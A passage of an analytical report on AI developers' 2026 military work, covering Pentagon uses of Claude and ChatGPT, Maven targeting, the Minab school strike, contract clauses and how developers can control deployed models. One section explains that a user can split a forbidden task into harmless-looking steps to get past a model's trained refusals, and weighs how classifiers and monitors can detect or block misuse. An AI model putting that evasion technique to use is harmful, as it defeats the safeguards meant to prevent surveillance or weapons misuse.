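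Most likely, the early movers saw a large future customer and believed serving it was right, and competition then made it easier for the rest to follow. How much that belief mattered is much harder to establish.

### Separating conviction from interest

The best evidence of the developers' motives would be internal documents from before each change, showing what executives expected to earn and which projects they turned down on principle. Most of the public evidence is statements the companies made at the time or afterwards, when they had a strong incentive to give the more attractive motive.

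A developer's convictions are easiest to distinguish from its commercial interests when the two conflict. In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost the business, which is good evidence that it meant what it said about limits on military AI. The refusal is weaker evidence about why Anthropic sought the work in the first place, since a company can enter a market for money and still have things it won't do there.

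Amodei's campaign against selling chips to China is weaker evidence of his motives than it looks. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and he may well believe the comparison. But Anthropic does not sell chips, and it would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer of them.

OpenAI's documents openly combine geopolitical and commercial motives. *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security* describes a program for foreign governments that aims to build a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI" and keep the most advanced infrastructure in America. Governments that join the coalition are also likely to become customers.

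*Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced OpenAI's principles for national-security work in July 2026. The principles give priority to partners that share OpenAI's values, but the company concedes that some American allies "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". For those countries, it may also consider strategic alignment, though that should not settle the question alone. A company guided only by the democratic argument would have less need for that clause. OpenAI would show real evidence of conviction if it turned down a rich, friendly and undemocratic government on these grounds.

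Google's 2025 statement offers nothing comparable. It committed the company to no action that would cost it anything.

### Does the argument feed the race it describes?

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI, thinks Amodei's strategy is self-defeating. He argues that if the West tries to win, China will almost certainly try too, and both will cut corners on safety in what he calls a "suicide race". Tegmark expects them to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at essentially all mental work, before anyone knows how to control it. Both sides would then lose, whichever built it first.

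He proposes instead that each country set safety standards for AI in its own interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. AI that people can control would go ahead, and general intelligence would wait until its developers could show that it was safe. The United States and China would then have a reason to align their standards and press other countries to follow.

Tegmark objects to the part of Amodei's plan that calls for "scaling quickly", not to military AI as such. He counts today's military systems as controllable tools, because commanders don't want to lose control of their own technology. A developer could drop that part of the plan and still sell the Pentagon a model that summarizes intelligence reports.

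*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay first published in Current Affairs, also accuses Amodei of making conflict more likely by stressing hostility toward China over cooperation. It rejects his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies because of what the American military does and who commands it.

Amodei answers that the threat does not depend on American rhetoric. China is second only to the United States in AI and already uses it for surveillance, including against the Uyghurs. He sees nothing that could stop an autocracy from using its AI abroad unless democracies have AI of comparable power. He accepts part of the political criticism. He lists democracies second among the actors that might abuse AI and notes that their safeguards are eroding in some places. He wants an international taboo on the worst uses but admits that the political mood is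 against it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI is more likely to escape human control or to make a dictatorship permanent. Tegmark points out that Amodei agrees AI could escape human control but expects developers to prevent it. Someone who doubts that they will prevent it will fear a race no matter who is ahead.

The other key question is how China would behave if America slowed down. In 2017, Beijing announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so Altman and Amodei did not start the competition, though they may have sped it up. Amodei gives good reasons for democracies to have powerful AI, but they don't address the worry that a public plan for overwhelming military superiority gives a rival reason to hurry.

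Superiority might also protect less than Amodei hopes. *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay* (North, 2025) compares crude AI to a "dirty" bomb in a suitcase, which could do great damage without matching an advanced arsenal.

### Taking part or staying out

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, criticized OpenAI for deleting "military and warfare" from its policy while AI was being used to target civilians in Gaza. She also called the remaining language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it.

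Later events support her point about vagueness, because a reader of the January 2024 policy could not have told whether OpenAI would go on to allow its AI to help with targeting. In October 2024 OpenAI still said its policies banned the use of its technology to harm people or destroy property. Its July 2026 principles allow AI to help with targeting, subject to extra scrutiny and "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, and do not rule out offensive military operations.

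OpenAI defends taking part by arguing that elected governments should decide how the state uses AI, and that they can't govern or defend against a technology they don't have. It also argues that a developer working with agencies can teach officials and their overseers where the models are unreliable. This is a reasonable argument for giving democratic governments access, but it doesn't oblige a company to supply every lawful use. OpenAI doesn't think it does either, since the document making this argument also lists uses the company will refuse.

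A more common defense is that if careful companies abstain, less careful ones will do the work. Project Maven supports only the claim that other companies will do the work. After Google left, the project continued, and the military later used Claude through Palantir's Maven system.

The second half, that a careful company makes the work safer by taking part, has mixed support. Being careful helped only while the customer was willing to accept the limits. Days after announcing its classified agreement in 2026, OpenAI got the Pentagon to accept added language against domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with commercially bought data. But Anthropic had been taking part for more than a year when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon still turned to another supplier.

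Every developer can also claim to be the careful one. OpenAI said that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's, and that other laboratories had weakened their guardrails. If each company treats such a claim as a reason to take on national-security work, all of them will do so.

The defense also assumes that each company decides alone. The Pentagon can easily replace one developer that refuses, but it would have much more trouble replacing all the leading ones if they refused the same thing. OpenAI says several of them broadly share its opposition to mass domestic surveillance and to AI that directs autonomous weapons. The company also asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company and to try to settle the dispute with Anthropic. Shared limits would do more for safety than the entry of any single careful firm, provided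 the companies held to them when the Pentagon pushed back.

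## What does the military use the models for?

Most people in the Pentagon who use a frontier model use it for office work. A smaller group of intelligence and operations staff use one through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google left in 2018. Officials have confirmed that the military used Maven to help find and strike targets in its 2026 war with Iran, but they have said very little about what the language model inside Maven did.

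### From report to decision

A commander who wants options for stopping missile launches from a stretch of coast can use Maven, which puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on a single map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

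Two kinds of AI process this material. Computer-vision models recognize objects in the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher. A language model such as Claude can summarize documents that an analyst uploads, answer questions about what the sensors have found, and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

The analyst then checks the summary. They can catch a false statement by opening the source, but an omission is much harder to catch because they would have to read all the reports, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

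A possible target then passes through several more hands. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the usual order:

1. The commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools.
3. A weapons specialist matches targets with available munitions.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike.
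5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff issue orders to the units.

Maven speeds up several of these steps. It can rank the aircraft or other forces available for a strike by time, distance and fuel, and a user can order the strike from the same screen. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

The analyst, the lawyer and the commander may all be relying on the same database entry, although each can in principle stop a mistake. A lawyer who reads "naval facility" in that entry will assess the consequences of hitting a naval facility, even if the entry is wrong. The later checks add much less protection unless someone compares the entry with recent imagery or another agency's records.

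### Office work on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its website for commercial AI models, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for sensitive but unclassified data (Impact Level 5). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the workforce that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the site, but it only became available on 31 August, along with xAI's Grok. The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too, until its dispute with Anthropic.

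The military mostly uses the models for routine work. The Pentagon describes its version of ChatGPT as a tool for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave more everyday examples, such as filling out travel forms, in DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Staff had built 100,000 agents on the site by April.

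The number of GenAI.mil users has grown quickly, though the official figures are not entirely consistent. *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reported 1.1 million unique users after two months. On 22 September a senior official put the total at 1.7 million, about 500,000 of whom used AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure higher than that total. The number of near-daily users is probably the most useful figure, since the totals may include people who logged in once. Maven, by comparison, had just over 100,000 users in September.

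The Pentagon also plans to offer frontier models on its Secret and Top Secret networks. In October it announced a pilot that will use AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). This is office work too, but a mistake could expose a secret or keep a document from someone who needs it.

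### Intelligence, planning, cyber operations and drones

The best-documented uses in **intelligence analysis** are in Maven, where models summarize information, answer questions and search for patterns. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, also describes a tool that uses a language model to search disclosure rules and help officials decide what intelligence they may share with allies.

The evidence is weaker for **operational planning**. Language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, according to Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery. In an invented scenario that Palantir demonstrated in 2023, an analyst asked an AI assistant about the battlefield and received proposed plans. The demonstration illustrated features Palantir still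 planned to build.

**Cyber operations** are harder to document. Anthropic's Pentagon terms allowed offensive operations, but that doesn't show that the military used the models for them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model, which has strong hacking abilities, despite the administration's ban on the company. OpenAI still cites its work with DARPA on cyber defense.

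Even less information is available on **drone defense**. OpenAI and Anduril announced their plan in December 2024, but there appears to be no public account of the resulting system in use.

### Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Public knowledge of Claude's role comes from press reports based on unnamed sources. According to CSIS's summary of those reports, the military used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system. According to Defense One's, Pentagon leaders planned the mission with Anthropic's tools. Neither account explains what Claude did. It may have helped plan the raid or only summarized background documents. Anthropic reportedly asked about the operation, and its question later became part of its dispute with the Pentagon.

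Officials have confirmed much more about the use of AI in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. On 11 March, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools were cutting work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said the next day that Maven combined the intelligence, found the unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

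Cooper spoke only of "a variety of advanced AI tools". But the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said that the department depended on a single AI vendor, and CSIS identifies Anthropic's models as the ones behind Maven's language features. Claude was therefore almost certainly available in Maven when the war began, but these statements don't show what people used it for.

The more dramatic claims come from unnamed sources. The Decoder summarizes a Washington Post report that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, and ranked them by importance. It also cites a Guardian report that Maven recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. These claims describe Maven as a whole, and much of its software is older than Claude. Defense One argues that Claude is an add-on that helps people work with Maven's other parts and does not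 directly recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) likewise wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because another part of Maven could produce a list of sites, which Claude could then sort or describe when an officer asked. Whether that counts as "suggesting targets" depends partly on how one defines the phrase.

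The public does not know what prompts officers gave Claude, what it produced, or how often they rejected its output. Anthropic may not know either. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its model. A monitor on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. It was also unclear when CSIS wrote which company's model would replace Claude in Maven.

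### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children, though other counts are higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The mistake began with outdated information about the building, which had once belonged to the military base next door. A fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. An intelligence analyst noticed it in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder, but the note never reached the targeting system.

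People then missed chances to catch the error. Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) reports, citing CNN's sources, that senior officers received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said that commanders ignored the warnings to avoid delaying the lists.

AI's share of the blame is disputed. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. In October, Bloomberg reported that, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, Maven had included the site among its recommended targets, some CENTCOM staff trusted those recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site (recounted in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

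Both accounts could be true. Maven did not create the false record, but it may have given the record more authority and left people less time to question it. Defense One plausibly concludes that the military was choosing targets faster than it could check its data, although CNN's sources suggest that commanders had a warning and chose speed anyway. It is unclear whether Claude handled the school's record. The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this, but it had not published them by 23 October, even though lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

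### How well do the models work?

There is very little public evidence on this, and the best-known numbers are not about language models.

The clearest error rate is for Maven's object recognition. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad conditions, such as poor weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since, and the figures don't measure how well Claude summarizes a report.

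The most impressive claimed benefit comes from the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The assessment compares an exercise with a real war two decades earlier, and it covers the whole Maven platform before Anthropic and Palantir announced that they were bringing Claude to classified networks.

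CSIS cites one anonymous NGA official's estimate that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no measurement of either, which the claim needs after Minab.

The evidence on office work is just as thin. Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Another official said his team had called an AI-assisted report its best in five years, but he didn't name the report. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, notes that the quality of the work remains an open question. The time savings may well be real, since these models are good at drafting from a pile of documents, but nobody has published a count of the errors or of the hours people spent correcting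 them.

A better test would give two groups of analysts the same reports, with some outdated records planted among them, and let only one group use a model. The Pentagon could then compare how long each group took and how many of the outdated records each caught. If it has run such a test on a frontier model, the results do not appear to be public.

### When does support become weapons use?

Developers and officials often distinguish between supporting a decision and using a weapon. The distinction is clear at the extremes, such as a model that fills out travel forms and one that picks a target and fires without human approval.

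Ranking targets falls in between. Suppose Maven lists 500 possible sites and the staff have time to study 50 before morning. The ranking largely determines which sites they consider. A person still approves every strike, so Cooper's assurance remains true, but a different ranking would have led to different strikes. A model can also shape the decision without recommending anything, for example by summarizing an old file as "naval facility" and leaving out a note about a school.

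Human approval protects people only if the person approving can disagree in practice. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output. The pace in Iran makes her worry reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the reviews were a formality. Reviewing each of the first day's 1,000 targets for an hour would take about 42 people working around the clock, which CENTCOM could manage, and staff could have reviewed many targets before the war.

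A rule against autonomous weapons covers only the final decision, but a model that ranks or describes targets influences that decision earlier. Staff officers have always ranked targets and written summaries without being considered weapons. That is a good reason to keep the commander responsible, but it doesn't settle what a developer has agreed to supply. A developer also can't always recognize targeting work from the request itself. An officer planning a strike and one planning an evacuation might both ask which buildings in a compound are occupied at night.

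## What do the contracts let a developer refuse?

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. The term lets the Pentagon use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's usage policy forbids. Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026) gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to add it. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

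Under this term, a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general (Defense One, 2026). The law of war and the constitutional limits on surveillance still apply, but the supplier loses the right to add its own limits.

The Pentagon had already demanded this of Anthropic in fall 2025, while the two were discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, and the memorandum extended the demand to all suppliers. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. He wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

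A developer that accepts a contract term allowing any lawful use can no longer forbid such a use, but it may still be able to prevent one, because permission to use a model doesn't guarantee that the model will answer every request.

### Four means of control

A developer can limit how a military customer uses its model through written terms, the model's training, the safety stack, and the choice of where the model runs and which of the developer's staff are present.

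Written terms give the developer grounds to object or to end the contract once it learns of a breach from the customer, a leak or the news, but they cannot stop the breach from happening.

A model trained to refuse certain requests can stop a breach as it happens, even when nobody from the company is watching. But the developer may never learn of the attempt. The model also has only the prompt and any attached files as context, so a user who splits a task into harmless-looking steps may get an answer to each.

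The safety stack gives a developer the most control if the developer runs it. A classifier, a smaller program that sorts prompts and answers by risk, can flag a request and block the reply. The developer can update the classifier without retraining the model. If the customer runs the safety stack, the developer may see nothing. On a classified network, even a developer that runs its own filters needs staff with security clearances to read the flagged material.

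A developer can monitor or cut off a model on a cloud server it controls, but not a copy on a drone or a field laptop (an "edge device"). Cleared engineers who work alongside the users might notice misuse that no filter would catch. They can stop it only if the contract gives them that authority, and they are not independent inspectors, because their job is to help the unit succeed.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

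Anthropic relied almost entirely on written terms. It was willing to drop most of its restrictions on the Pentagon but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare even where the law allowed them.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contractual limits on use. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. It also can't read the prompts or see the scores from the monitor on Claude Gov, and the monitor cannot block anything.

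A deployed Claude model also does not change on its own, and Anthropic can't patch it as a software company patches a program. To change how it behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the replacement before approving it, and Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises those tests.

Anthropic therefore could not detect a breach, and only the refusals left in Claude Gov's training might have stopped one. If Anthropic had given up the two written restrictions, it would have had almost no control left. The same facts count against the Pentagon's later worry that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war, since the court found no evidence that it had any way to do so.

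A company in this position can still decline to supply the next version. Refusing takes time to have an effect, but models improve so quickly that a customer who insists on having new ones within 30 days would soon notice the difference.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI, by contrast, accepted a clause letting the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes". It says technical controls protect its three red lines, which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. On 28 February 2026, the day after reaching the agreement, OpenAI published a description of it along with some of the clauses.

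According to that description, the models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the safety stack and keeps "full discretion" over it. OpenAI can run and update classifiers to check for itself that nobody crosses the red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

OpenAI argues that this protects its limits better than a usage policy alone, and it has a point. If the system works as described, OpenAI can detect and block some breaches, which Anthropic could not do.

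But the clauses OpenAI published do not mention the safety stack, the cloud or the staff. Outsiders know about these only from the company's summary, which does not explain who reads a flagged prompt, what happens next, or whether an OpenAI employee can halt a use. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He runs a competitor and was angry at the time, so his opinion is not strong evidence, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to refute it.

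The published clauses also leave open what happens if OpenAI's filters block a lawful request. The Pentagon "may use" the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI can argue that this wording permits use without guaranteeing that the system will answer. The Pentagon could reply that the permission means little if OpenAI can block lawful requests.

### The clause on autonomous weapons

OpenAI's summary of its red line has no exceptions, but the contract clause is conditional. It bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control.

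OpenAI cites only one weapons rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It mainly requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each target. A commander could arguably meet the standard by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets, as long as the weapon stays within the time and area the commander intended.

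The directive controls autonomous weapons through testing and approval. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. Some weapons don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they attack objects;
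- supervised weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed craft in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects.

Autonomous cyber capabilities are outside the directive altogether.

When the current version of the directive came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". An autonomous weapon that has passed its tests and received its approvals complies with department policy, so OpenAI's clause would most likely not stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's model to direct that weapon.

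OpenAI could answer that the clause is a real ban because "appropriate levels of human judgment" is itself a requirement of human control and applies to every weapon. The Pentagon has given this reading some support. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe military practice, but the directive doesn't require it. The directive provides for weapons that a person only supervises, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons with more autonomy than that.

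The clause still has some value because it makes a violation of Pentagon policy a breach of contract, for which OpenAI says it could end the agreement. But it is much weaker than Anthropic's restriction, which would have applied to approved weapons too. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that already require human approval under the same authorities.

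### Does the contract fix the law as of signing?

OpenAI says in its published FAQ that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that its models would therefore have to meet today's standards even if the government later relaxed them.

The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for only one rule, in a sentence about testing that cites the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the Pentagon must keep testing AI in weapons to the 2023 standard. But the sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, which would normally mean the policy in force when the Pentagon uses the model.

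The surveillance clauses are no clearer about whether later changes in the law would apply. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both statutes many times. Elsewhere the clauses refer to "applicable" law and directives. The unpublished part of the contract may fix all of these as they stood on a particular date, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing that part.

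On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. If the update loosens the approval rules, OpenAI and the Pentagon may disagree about which version their contract refers to.

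The Pentagon might not need to rewrite the directive, because Hegseth's board can waive requirements that do not come from statute, and the directive is department policy. His memorandum does not mention the directive, so this is only a possibility.

### The surveillance clauses

OpenAI got better terms on surveillance, but only on its second attempt. The February text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which did not rule out monitoring under some constraint, and it did not address information that is for sale.

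The terms added on 2 March bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. They also prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data the Pentagon has bought. Unlike the weapons clause, the surveillance clause prohibits a specific activity. Agencies can often buy personal data lawfully, so the clause probably rules out some things the law would allow.

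The clause also has gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" would not cover an analyst who collects Americans' messages while investigating a foreigner. Because the clause opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", a government lawyer could also argue that it only restates existing limits, though the specific mention of purchased data makes that argument harder.

The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement and would need a new one to do so. This may be the most useful of the March changes, because it is much easier to check which agency has an account than what an analyst intended.

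### Can a model in the cloud direct a weapon?

OpenAI also relies on a limit on where its models can run. It says that its agreement covers only cloud deployment, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself.

This is a good argument about one kind of weapon. A drone that has to keep attacking after the enemy jams its radio can't depend on a distant data center, and the largest models need far more computing power than a small drone can carry.

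The argument that a model confined to the cloud cannot power autonomous weapons is weak for weapons that stay connected. Suppose a model on a cloud server reads the sensor reports, chooses a target, assigns a missile battery and sends the order, and the battery fires without waiting for a person. The choice of target is automatic even though the missile carries no language model. CSIS argues that the military should treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, whether the software is an autonomous weapon does not depend on where it runs.

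Hegseth's memorandum makes the example less hypothetical. One of its seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The memorandum calls this work decision support and does not order the removal of human approval, but the work could run on a server.

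A planning program may also fall outside Directive 3000.09, which applies only to weapon systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon a critical gap. OpenAI's claim depends on a narrow definition. Cloud-only deployment makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but to prevent the rest, OpenAI needs its filters to identify what the Pentagon is doing.

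### Google, xAI and the agreements of May 2026

Much less is known about the other developers' terms. In April 2026 Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* describes the deal as having no exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons. That account relies on one anonymous source who spoke to The Information, and Google has not confirmed the terms. The agreement also reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations and has the company help adjust its filters when the government asks.

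If that is right, Google's filters may still catch accidents and clumsy prompts, but they won't stop a use the Pentagon has decided on, because the Pentagon can have them changed on request.

xAI signed "without apparent restrictions", according to The Next Web. Its contract is not public, so this may mean only that nobody outside has seen any.

| Developer | Written limits | Can it see a breach? | Can it stop one? |
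|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (until its exclusion) | No mass surveillance of Americans; no lethal autonomous warfare | No | Only through the model's trained refusals |
| OpenAI | No deliberate domestic surveillance; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account, through its filters |
| Google (as reported) | No exceptions to lawful use | Not known | No veto, and filters adjustable on request |
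| xAI | None apparent | Not known | Not known |

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup. Oracle joined the list a few hours later. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still working out the details. The announcements did not specify when the models would be available or how much, if anything, the Pentagon would pay.

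Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He said the new group included suppliers of open-source models, proprietary developers and infrastructure companies.

Suppliers of open-source models, such as Meta with Llama, have less control because they don't maintain filters on a downloaded model and can't withdraw access to it. A proprietary developer that wants to keep its safety stack now competes with companies that don't have one.

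### The June order against vendor control

OpenAI's technical controls may also conflict with presidential policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the military depends on. Companies also must not "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

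The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* describes this requirement as stopping a company from withdrawing a deployed model, even over safety concerns, and connects the order to the dispute with Anthropic. But Anthropic could not disable or modify its deployed models, so its technical arrangements already met the requirement. OpenAI's arrangements are harder to reconcile with it, because a classifier prevents a use when it blocks a reply, and updating the classifier may count as a material change.

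If the words about knowledge and approval apply to the whole list, OpenAI can keep its filters as long as the government agrees to them. If they apply only to modifications, the order allows no filter that can block military work. Even the first reading gives OpenAI less than "full discretion", since it would need the government's consent to change its own safety stack.

The order does not itself change signed contracts. It directs agencies to carry out the policy "through contractual clauses or other means" and, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against it. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. A developer negotiating a renewal would therefore have to justify keeping its filters despite a stated presidential policy.

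### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight. When Hegseth excluded Anthropic in February, he wrote that the decision belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Michael complained that Anthropic's terms would restrict the department more than the law does.

This argument has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company can change its usage policy whenever it likes. A commander would also struggle to plan an operation if each software supplier set its own rules. Amodei accepted part of the argument, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

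Anthropic's reply, as Amodei put it to Michael, was that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency may lawfully buy the location records of millions of phones. For years the owners' main protection was that nobody had time to read them all. A model can read them all and write a profile of each owner, and the purchase is still lawful. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

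Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons for a different reason. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and that a mistake could be grave. This is a supplier's judgment about its own product, and it would apply even if the law had no flaws.

The Pentagon is right that companies are a poor substitute for legislators, but an "any lawful use" term does not put legislators in charge. Congress has written few rules for these tools, and where it has written none, the limits come largely from department policy, which the defense secretary can change. The complaint about a "veto" applies better to a company that can block requests during an operation than to one that refuses in advance to supply a use, because an advance refusal leaves the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere. By that measure, Anthropic asked for less power over operations than OpenAI says it has.

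Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, told NOTUS in June that current law was not keeping up with AI. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon or to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned that any policy might be out of date within six months. In October the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put such limits in the bill.

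The draft would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" when AI is used to plan attacks. That standard comes from Directive 3000.09, and neither the directive nor the senators defined it. Making it law would stop a defense secretary from dropping it, but a court or a contractor would still have to work out whether a person must approve each target.

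## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its contracts after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for publicly criticizing it. But in September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that a different law allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems.

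### The negotiations

The dispute began in fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon demanded an "all lawful uses" term, and Anthropic would not give up its last two restrictions. From 4 December to 4 March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, discussed those restrictions by email and exchanged draft contract language.

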